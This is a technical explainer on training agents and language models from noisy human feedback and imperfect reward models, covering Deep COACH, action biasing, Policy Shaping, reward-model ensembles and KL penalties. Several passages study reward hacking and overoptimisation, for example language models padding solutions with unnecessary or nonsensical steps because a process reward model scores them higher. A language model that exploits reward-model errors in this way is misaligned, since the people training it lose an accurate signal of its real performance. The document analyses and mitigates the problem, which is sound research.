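Deep COACH, the neural-network version that Arumugam and colleagues tested in Minecraft, has to learn from fewer than a hundred scores, so it stores each score with up to ten of the steps that led to it. At every time step, the program draws 16 of these windows at random, computes a trace for each, and applies the average update. Feedback trains only the network's last two layers, which are small. The researchers had already trained the earlier layers to compress screen images, without human scores, and then froze them.

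A stored window comes from an older policy, so the program multiplies each step's contribution by

current probability of the action / its probability at the time

If an action had a probability of 0.6 when the agent took it and now has a probability of 0.3, the correction halves its contribution. This is valid only if the agent chose its actions at random with the recorded probabilities, but Deep COACH always takes the most probable action.

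Greedy action selection also undermines the baseline argument. If an agent samples its actions, the effects of equal praise for every action cancel out on average. If it always takes the action it currently rates highest, only that action receives the praise and its rating rises further above the others, so a generous trainer can strengthen an arbitrary early choice.

The training term that keeps Deep COACH's probabilities close to equal works against this. It is an entropy bonus, and entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities:

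H = −Σ π(a) × log π(a)

The policy's entropy, H, is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. Deep COACH adds β × ∇H to every update, with β = 1.5, which pulls the probabilities back towards equality. In an idealised case, an approved action always earns +1, two others earn −1, and the agent samples its actions. The policy that maximises reward plus β × H then makes each probability proportional to exp(reward/β), so the approved action's probability settles at 65 per cent. Without the entropy bonus, it would approach 100 per cent and become very hard to change.

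Arumugam and colleagues hoped the bonus would make the agent responsive and keep early misleading feedback from locking in its behaviour. It does make mistakes easier to reverse, but it also lets misleading feedback cause them more easily.

### Letting the human model influence the choice

When a task already has a programmed reward, an agent can use human feedback as guidance and leave the final decision to what it learns from the reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways of doing this in Mountain Car. They first trained a TAMER model Ĥ, then used it to help a conventional program that learns Q values. Two of the methods change only the choice of action:

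Action biasing: a = argmax [Q(s, a) + β × Ĥ(s, a)]

Control sharing: with probability min(β, 1), take argmax Ĥ(s, a); otherwise choose as usual

The weight β starts high and shrinks by 2 per cent after each attempt, so it halves about every 34 attempts. The human model guides early exploration, and its errors matter less as the agent gains experience.

Action biasing and control sharing respond differently to an error in the human model. Suppose stepping forward has a Q value of 6 and waiting has 5, but the human model wrongly scores waiting 1.5 points higher. With β = 1, action biasing gives waiting the higher total, 6.5 against 6. After 21 attempts, β has fallen to 0.65 and the robot steps forward. Under control sharing, the robot would still follow the human model 65 per cent of the time. Action biasing also takes into account how strongly the human model prefers an action, whereas control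 sharing uses only the order and so treats a preference of 1.5 points the same as one of 0.01.

Knox and Stone ran each method for 500 attempts with two human models, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of 19. Action biasing collected the most total reward with both models, and control sharing came second. With the better model, only these two methods collected more than an agent that simply followed the model. The methods worked best when the agent started with low Q values. If the values start too high, they can only fall as the agent tries actions, so the actions the trainer recommends soon look worse than those it hasn't tried.

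In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) repeated the comparison and added a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. Action biasing and control sharing again did best across a range of β values. Adding the predicted human score to the programmed reward, the approach researchers most often suggest, had no significant effect on the new task even at its best setting. They concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it alters what the agent learns about values.

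The most relevant test is in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011). Two of the researchers trained agents for ten attempts each while the agents also learned from the programmed reward. Following some of the resulting human models greedily would have made the car loop forever from certain starting points. The table gives the average number of steps per attempt with action biasing, where lower is better.

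| Human model when followed greedily | Training from the start | After 20 attempts | After 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the goal | 98 | 102 | 104 |
| Sometimes loops forever | 99 | 103 | 103 |

Only a few models, all from expert trainers, had a flaw that would have trapped a purely greedy agent, and it made almost no difference here. Agents that added the human score to the reward did much worse. They improved at first, but their performance collapsed within 50 attempts of the end of training and took about another 100 to recover.

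This protection depends on a reliable programmed reward. If human feedback is the only source of information, no second signal can correct the human model.

### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Policy Shaping replaces the predicted score with a probability that an action is right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, assume that each "right" or "wrong" label is correct with a known probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is

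C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

| Labels correct (C) | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 94% | 99.9% |

One label from an unreliable trainer therefore has little influence, but several consistent labels have a lot. The agent multiplies these probabilities by those it has learned from the programmed reward, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose its own experience gives waiting 70 per cent and stepping 30 per cent, and a trainer with C = 0.8 has labelled stepping "right" once. If only one of the two actions can be optimal, the feedback gives stepping 80 per cent and waiting 20 per cent. The products are 0.24 for stepping and 0.14 for waiting, so the robot steps forward 63 per cent of the time.

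Griffith and colleagues tested their algorithm, Advise, on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. A program supplied the labels, some of them wrong by design. In the table, 0 is the result of learning without feedback and 1 is the best possible. Each cell gives Pac-Man first and Frogger second.

| Method | All labels right | 80% right, half the actions labelled | 55% right |
|---|---|---|---|
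| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.13 / 0.22 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.33 / 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −0.18 / 0.01 | −2.87 / −0.32 |
| Adding feedback to the reward | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.05 | −0.47 / 0.00 |

When labels were barely better than chance, Advise did about as well as an agent without feedback. Control sharing, the only method here that gives full control to the action with the best feedback, did far worse. The comparison favours Advise because the researchers gave it the true value of C and kept the other methods at settings they had tuned for perfect feedback. They acknowledge that other settings might have helped those methods.

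The formula also assumes that the trainer's errors are independent. If the trainer misunderstands the task, more feedback can make the agent more confident in a bad action. With C = 0.8, for example, calling a bad action "right" ten more times than "wrong" gives odds of about a million to one in that action's favour.

A table of label counts is no use when the agent rarely sees the same state twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a small ensemble of neural networks to predict which actions are right. Their loss function includes a parameter, C, that limits the penalty for contradicting a label. With C = 0.75, the penalty is only −ln 0.25, about 1.4, even when a network gives a label zero probability of being right. Under the ordinary loss, the penalty would grow without limit as that probability approached zero, forcing the network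 to fit mistaken labels.

Wei and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm against DQN-TAMER, which combines predicted human scores with learned Q values. With the best of ten settings for each method, theirs did 14 per cent better when 75 per cent of the labels were correct. The differences at 60 and 100 per cent were not significant. Averaged over 100 random settings with 60 per cent correct labels, DQN-TAMER did significantly worse than learning without feedback, while Wei and colleagues' method did not. The labels again came from a program, and their method was also given the correct value of C.

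### Random errors in language-model training

Language models provide a larger test of whether policy gradients tolerate noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and flipped 40 per cent of the rewards, so many wrong answers earned credit and many right ones did not. Accuracy still rose from 5 to 72 per cent, compared with 75 per cent when all the rewards were correct.

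This fits the earlier calculations for flipped labels. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, flipping 40 per cent of the rewards turns the average reward into 0.4 + 0.2 × the true reward. Subtracting a baseline removes the constant 0.4, and the remaining signal still favours right answers, at a fifth of its original strength.

But the experiment doesn't prove that the model learned from this weak signal. In the same study, rewarding typical reasoning phrases without checking the answers also raised accuracy above 70 per cent. Much of the improvement may have come from drawing out abilities the model already had, and that would require little information about which answers were correct.

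*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains models with entirely random rewards. It compares two versions of the language model OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its first training stage and one from early in the next. Both received the same stored answers and random rewards in 16 paired runs of 500 updates. The later version gained more on average, and its results varied more. The rewards contained no information about correctness, so the difference must come from the models. An experiment on noise tolerance therefore needs a comparison run with random rewards on the same model. Otherwise, a gain under 40 per cent noise could be one that the model would have made without useful feedback.

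### Errors that always point the same way

Systematic errors accumulate much faster than random ones. Suppose each update contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 and a constant bias of 0.1. After 100 updates, the random errors and the bias each add up to about 10. After 10,000 updates, the random errors add up to about 100 and the bias to 1,000.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that such errors led language models with up to 7 billion parameters to produce nonsensical text or unnecessary reasoning steps, because these raised the score. The models were trained with process reward models, which score each step of a solution as well as the final answer. If a program added up the scores of all steps, for example, ten good steps worth 0.8 each would earn 8 points, while twenty padded steps worth 0.6 each would earn 12. The researchers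 reduced the problem by clipping the rewards and by keeping the total within bounds.

Once a reward model is fixed, noise from its training acts like bias. If chance in its training led it to overrate one kind of answer by half a point, it adds half a point to every such answer the language model writes. Sampling more answers doesn't average this out. A policy gradient exploits the error more slowly than best-of-N, but it still exploits it, which is why the overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues fall for reinforcement learning too. Smaller steps protect against errors in fresh human labels, but errors built into a reward model call for new labels, a refitted model or some allowance for uncertainty.

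### Too little spread slows learning

Reducing every kind of variance would also be a mistake, because a policy gradient depends on differences between rewards. In the baseline example, a reward difference of D gives a gradient of D/4, which is 0.25 when the rewards differ by 1. If a reward model always scores the better answer higher, but by only 0.01, the gradient is 0.0025 and learning starts 100 times more slowly.

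Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this result. However accurate a reward model is, the language model improves slowly if the scores of its own answers have little variance. The minimum time to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows in proportion to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

so a thousandfold reduction in variance makes this minimum ten times as long. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, support the theory. A less accurate reward model with more spread can teach faster than a perfectly accurate one with very little.

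For example, suppose one reward model ranks the two answers correctly for every prompt, with a gap of 0.01. Another has a gap of 1 but ranks them wrongly for 20 per cent of prompts. At first, the average progress per prompt is proportional to 0.01 with the first model and to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 with the second, so training with the second model is 60 times faster. This advantage is temporary, because enough training with the second model would also reinforce the wrong answer for a fifth of the prompts.

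The spread of scores also depends on the language model. A reward model may separate good poems from bad ones clearly but give nearly equal scores to sixteen good poems. It would then be almost useless for training a model that already writes good poems, though it could still help a weaker one. Razin and colleagues conclude that developers can't judge a reward model by its accuracy alone, or without considering which language model it will train.

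Multiplying all the scores by 100 would enlarge the gradient, but it would also enlarge the errors by the same factor. If the real differences between answers are around 0.01 and the reward model's errors are around 0.2, the larger scores only make the language model learn the errors faster. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it can still benefit from an accurate reward model whose scores are too close together for efficient training.

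## How can an agent allow for uncertainty in its reward model?

A greedy agent treats every score as equally reliable, so it can't distinguish a good option from one with a high but very uncertain score. One remedy, which researchers call pessimism, is to estimate how far each score could be wrong and lower the scores of uncertain options before choosing. A simpler approach doesn't use this estimate and instead limits how far the scores can move the agent from a starting policy that the designer trusts.

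### Combining several reward models

The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models and measure how much they disagree. The models must differ in some way, or they will all make the same errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built five reward models from the same pretrained language model and the same comparisons. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, introduced differences earlier, by pretraining five language models with different seeds. They then turned each into five reward models, which gave 25 for every task and model size.

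The program must then combine the members' scores into one. In this invented example, five models score three answers:

| Answer (true reward) | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3) | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| B (2) | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| C (1) | 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Given a choice between A and B, an agent that uses the mean picks B, because one faulty model overrates B by 7 points. An agent that uses the minimum or the penalised mean picks A. If C is also available, the agent picks C under all three rules, because every model overrates C by about the same amount.

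Averaging five reward models reduces independent noise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Taking the minimum instead gives a deliberately low estimate, which averages 1.16 standard deviations below the true value if the five errors are independent and normally distributed. Adding more models makes the mean more accurate but pushes the minimum further below the true value.

Coste and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation. With a multiplier of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers an answer's score by only 0.02 points, while a standard deviation of 2 lowers it by 2 points. The penalty is therefore negligible for small disagreements and substantial for large ones.

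Models fitted to comparisons need adjusting before some of these rules make sense. Comparisons determine only differences between scores, so one model may score every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do. A rule that takes the minimum would then always use that model's score and ignore the other four. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

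### Subtracting the uncertainty

The earlier example with ten actions shows how much a penalty can help. One action has a true reward of 1 and a nearly exact score, while nine worthless actions have scores with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the good action's score to 0.9. A worthless action then wins only if its raw estimate exceeds 1.9, so the chance of an error is

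1 − Φ(1.9)⁹ = 1 − 0.971⁹ ≈ 0.23

The error rate falls from about 79 per cent to about 23 per cent, close to the 21 per cent that shrinkage achieved with a prior variance of 1. The penalty doesn't require a prior, but the designer has to choose its size. Subtracting half a standard deviation gives an error rate of about 50 per cent, and subtracting two gives about 2 per cent.

A larger penalty isn't always better, because the uncertain action may be the best one. Suppose that a familiar action is worth 1 and its score is again nearly exact, while a rarely scored action is worth 2 and its score has a standard deviation of 1. Without a penalty, the agent correctly chooses the rarely scored action 84 per cent of the time. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score reduces this to 54 per cent.

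In live training, pessimism also makes the problem of untried actions worse. The robot avoids actions with few scores, so the trainer never gets a chance to score them. Pessimism suits a fixed reward model, when the agent can't collect more feedback before it has to choose.

The calculation also assumes that the agent knows each standard deviation exactly, but an estimate of it from an ensemble of five models is typically wrong by about a third. Greedy selection then favours options whose uncertainty the ensemble has underestimated, just as it favours options with overestimated scores.

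### Early results with language models

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a set-up like Gao and colleagues', with a large "gold" reward model standing in for people. They trained one set of reward models on clean labels and another on data with 25 per cent of the labels flipped, to imitate human disagreement. With the main reward models, which had 44 million parameters, they used best-of-N to choose from up to 12,500 answers per prompt.

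Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones, compared with the average result from a single reward model. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 70 per cent.) With noisy labels, the gold score still eventually fell when the program used the mean, but not when it used the minimum or the variance penalty. All five members had learned from the same flipped labels, so their disagreement came from the random seeds and could reveal a bad label only indirectly.

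Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion. On held-out comparisons of summaries, their 25 medium-sized reward models were all about 69 per cent accurate, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Yet more than half the time, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different summaries from the same set of 16.

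Ensembles of five reward models beat single models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs beat those whose members differed only in later training. Taking the minimum of the members' scores worked less well than using the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation. Some failures occurred with every ensemble. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat assistants overused formulaic layouts. All the members had learned to reward these features, so combining their scores didn't prevent the failures.

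The two papers don't necessarily conflict. Coste and colleagues added random label errors, and an ensemble can average out some of the effects of those errors. Human preferences can also contain consistent patterns, such as a liking for long answers, that mislead every member of the ensemble in the same way.

Ensembles also use more memory and computation, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites as a reason to look for uncertainty estimates that need only one reward model. The ten scoring layers that Banerjee and colleagues trained on one frozen base took up 9.34 gigabytes, compared with roughly 90 for ten complete models. But sharing a base removes the differences in pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

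### When every member makes the same mistake

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain which errors an ensemble can detect. Their explanation rests on the covariance between two models' errors, which is positive when the models tend to overrate the same answers. In the simplest case, model j's error on an answer is

eⱼ = c + uⱼ

Here c is an error that all the models share, and uⱼ is model j's own independent error. Both vary from answer to answer. With J models, the error of their mean score has variance

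Var(c) + Var(u)/J

while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their mean, is

(J − 1)/J × Var(u)

The shared error appears only in the first formula. Adding models never reduces it, and disagreement never reveals it. Suppose that two ensembles of five contain equally accurate models, each with an error variance of 1.25:

| Ensemble | Shared variance | Each model's own variance | Variance of the mean's error | Disagreement |
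|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.2 |
| Independent errors | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The ensemble with five times as much disagreement has only about a quarter of the error variance, so a designer who preferred the ensemble whose members agreed more would choose the worse one. The five models in the first ensemble reduce the variance only as much as 1.2 independent models would. In one test of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

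Greedy selection makes the shared error matter more. If the errors of the mean score have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance v, and no bias that affects every answer equally, the average overestimate of the best of K answers is at most

√(2v × ln K)

For 32 answers, the limit is 2.7 points for the ensemble with mostly shared errors and 1.3 for the other.

No formula based only on the models' scores can solve this problem. If five models all give an answer a score of 4, the answer could be worth 4, or it could be worth 1 and all five could be overrating it. Detecting such an error requires outside evidence. For the trainers whose camera hides the robot's hand, that evidence could come from a sensor on the button.

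The outside check can also be noisy. If a developer treats one person's ratings as the truth, every mistake that person makes will look like an error all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two independent checks. The developer subtracts each set of ratings from the models' scores and measures the covariance between the two sets of differences. The errors in the ratings then cancel on average, provided they are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors.

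Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining scores by using five reward models to choose from 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The plain mean chose a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the uncertainty penalty for 13 each, and the best single model for 9. None of the differences from the mean was statistically clear. The mean was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the average single model (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). The small language model that wrote the answers was right only about 3 per cent of the time, so this test could easily miss a useful difference between the rules.

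### Penalising unfamiliar answers

One reward model can also provide an uncertainty signal if a program measures how unusual each answer is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, developed a version for best-of-N that they call caution. It reverses a method from reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for visiting unfamiliar places:

1. The language model writes ordinary answers to a set of training questions. Nobody needs to label them.
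2. The frozen reward model converts each answer into internal features, the numbers from which it will later calculate a score.
3. A smaller network learns to predict those features. It becomes accurate on typical answers but usually remains inaccurate on unusual ones.
4. When the system chooses between N new answers, it calculates each answer's prediction error α, the squared distance between predicted and actual features. It then returns the answer with the highest value of r̂ − λ × α, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

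The researchers trained the smaller network on answers to GSM8K problems. They then tested caution on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500 problems and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
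| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

The caution penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, although accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak. On the other two tasks, choosing the most typical answer without the reward model worked better than combining typicality with reward, so the reward model was unreliable there. The experiment shows that typicality was useful on those tasks, but it provides less evidence that the penalty can correct a generally reliable reward model.

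Part of the benefit may come from the format of the answers. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. That answer also ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A system that prefers familiar formats will do well when the task requires them.

The choice of features mattered. When the smaller network predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75 per cent on GSM8K. Larger predictors fitted the features more closely but selected slightly worse answers. Yu, Wu and Block suggest that a predictor can become good enough to predict the features of unusual answers too, which removes the warning signal.

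The penalty depends on how unfamiliar an answer is to the smaller network, not on how noisy its labels are. It will therefore be small for a common kind of answer that people often mislabel, and it may be large for an original and excellent answer. The method works best when the reward model's worst errors are on answers unlike those the language model normally writes.

### Softened selection and the KL penalty

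An agent can also limit the damage from bad scores without estimating how uncertain each one is. Instead of always taking the highest score, it chooses option y with probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r̂(y)/τ) / Z

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the scores influence the choice. As τ approaches zero, the agent becomes greedy, and as τ grows, it returns to the starting policy. To apply the rule to best-of-N, a program can draw N answers from the starting policy and choose each with probability proportional to exp(r̂/τ). The starting policy has already influenced which answers are available.

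This rule is the exact solution to a problem developers often set when they train language models. As Liu and colleagues describe, they maximise the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence:

E[r̂(y)] − τ × KL(π, π₀)

To see why, call the softened policy π*. Taking logarithms of its formula gives r̂ = τ × [ln(π*/π₀) + ln Z]. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives

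τ × ln Z − τ × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when that divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*.

The benefit of softened selection depends on the starting policy. In the ten-action example, a robot that starts with equal probabilities and uses τ = 1 chooses the good action roughly 17 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a greedy robot. If the starting policy already gives the good action a probability of 50 per cent, softened selection raises this to about 64 per cent. The rule uses the knowledge in the starting policy but doesn't account for the greater reliability of the good action's score.

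Softening wastes information when the reward model is good. Suppose the starting policy gives a correct answer 10 per cent of the time, and the reward model always scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0. Greedy selection is right whenever a correct answer is available. With τ = 1, the softened policy is right only 23 per cent of the time. Lowering τ to 0.25 raises this to 86 per cent, but it also gives errors more influence if the scores are noisy.

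A KL penalty and an ensemble can work together. When Coste and colleagues trained language models with 25 per cent of the labels flipped, a single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and that penalty noticeably reduced performance. With an ensemble that used the minimum or the variance penalty, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss. The ensemble's better scores let the language model move further from its starting point safely.

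### Making the penalty depend on the variance

The ordinary KL penalty does not depend on how reliable the scores are. Banerjee and colleagues proposed a penalty that is larger for answers with uncertain scores. In their example, three options start with equal probabilities, and the worst has such an uncertain score that it sometimes appears to be the best. Using 1,000 simulated sets of scores, they compared a policy that ignores the uncertainty with one that accounts for it. The chance of ending up worse than the starting policy was 39 per cent for the first and 0.15 per cent for the second.

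They also prove that allowing for the variance never increases this risk if the errors are independent and normal and the designer knows their variances. The proof omits the requirement that an agent's probabilities sum to 1. Restoring it raises the calculated risk of the variance-aware method but doesn't change which method is safer. The figure of 0.15 per cent would correspond to one and a half simulations out of 1,000, so it may come from the simpler formula. If so, it is too low.

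For language models, they multiply the logarithm in the KL penalty by each answer's variance:

E[r̂(y)] − β × E[σ²(y) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

The paper gives the optimal policy as

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r̂(y) / (β × σ²(y)))

If all the variances are equal, this is ordinary softened selection. Otherwise, the published formula depends on where zero lies on the score scale, which comparisons can't determine. Take two equally likely answers that both score 2, with variances of 1 and 4, and set β = 1. The formula gives the more certain answer a probability of 82 per cent. Subtracting 4 from both scores leaves them equal, but the more certain answer's probability drops to 18 per cent. The exact solution avoids this problem by subtracting a constant from the scores before dividing by the variance. The published proof drops that constant when it divides the whole objective by a variance that differs between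 answers.

Banerjee and colleagues' training experiments apply the penalty directly, so the mistake in the formula doesn't affect them. They tested seven combinations of a language model and a source of scores, and trained 80 policies with each method for every combination. GPT-2 used the ensemble of ten reward models. The other language models used scores from commercial chat models, which gave a range for each answer. The researchers drew a random score from that range and treated its midpoint as the true reward. The table shows four of the seven combinations, with the ordinary method first in each cell:

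| Language model and source of scores | Average true reward | Variance between policies | Chance of doing worse than the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ensemble | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.076 / 0.012 | 29% / 5% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09 / 33.06 | 0.18 / 0.02 | 36% / 7% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21 / 29.25 | 0.13 / 0.04 | 48% / 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 46.01 / 46.00 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 29% / 24% |

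The variance-aware method gave steadier results in all seven combinations, but its average reward was not significantly different in any of them. Steadier results may matter to a developer who can train only one policy, because an unlucky run is less likely to make the model worse, while a developer who can train many policies and test them reliably may prefer more variation, because the best run could then be better.

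The evidence for lower risk is weaker than the paper claims. The paper reports a significant reduction in all seven combinations, but only four are significant in an ordinary two-proportion test with 80 policies per group. The three smallest differences, including the last two in the table, could easily be due to chance.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of treating uncertain answers differently. As published, the ordinary method gives every answer a penalty weight of 1, while the variance-aware method uses the answer's variance as the weight. If most variances are above 1, the variance-aware method has a stronger penalty overall, which could also make its results steadier. Its advantage shrank when the researchers narrowed the range of possible scores. They attribute this to smaller differences between the variances, but a narrower range would normally also reduce the average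 variance. Comparing the method with an equally strong ordinary penalty would separate the two explanations.

### Choosing a method for the error

| Method | What it needs | Independent noise | Unequal noise | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble mean | Several reward models | Reduces it | Ignores the differences | Leaves it unchanged |
| Minimum, or mean minus disagreement | Several reward models; the second also needs a penalty size | Discounts scores that vary between models | Helps if disagreement reflects the noise | Leaves it unchanged |
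| Caution | A small extra network and unlabelled typical answers | Doesn't measure it | Helps if unusual answers have the noisiest scores | Helps only if the bias favours unusual answers |
| Softened selection or KL penalty | A trusted starting policy and a temperature | Limits its influence | Treats all scores alike | Limits its influence |
| Variance-weighted penalty | A trusted starting policy and a variance for each answer | Limits its influence | Restricts uncertain answers more | Limits it, but can't detect it |

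None of these methods needs extra human labels to calculate its scores, although checked answers help set the penalty size or the temperature. Capping N also needs checked answers, and it limits every kind of error that grows with more search.

A developer needs new information to correct a bias that all the reward models share. One approach is to collect preferences on the answers the trained language model now produces, refit the reward model and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this for four rounds, with a gold reward model in place of people. The reward models became more robust with each round, especially when the researchers kept the comparisons from all earlier rounds. The gains shrank after three rounds for most versions of the method, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth in every version. With human labellers, this approach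 would still miss an error that every labeller makes.
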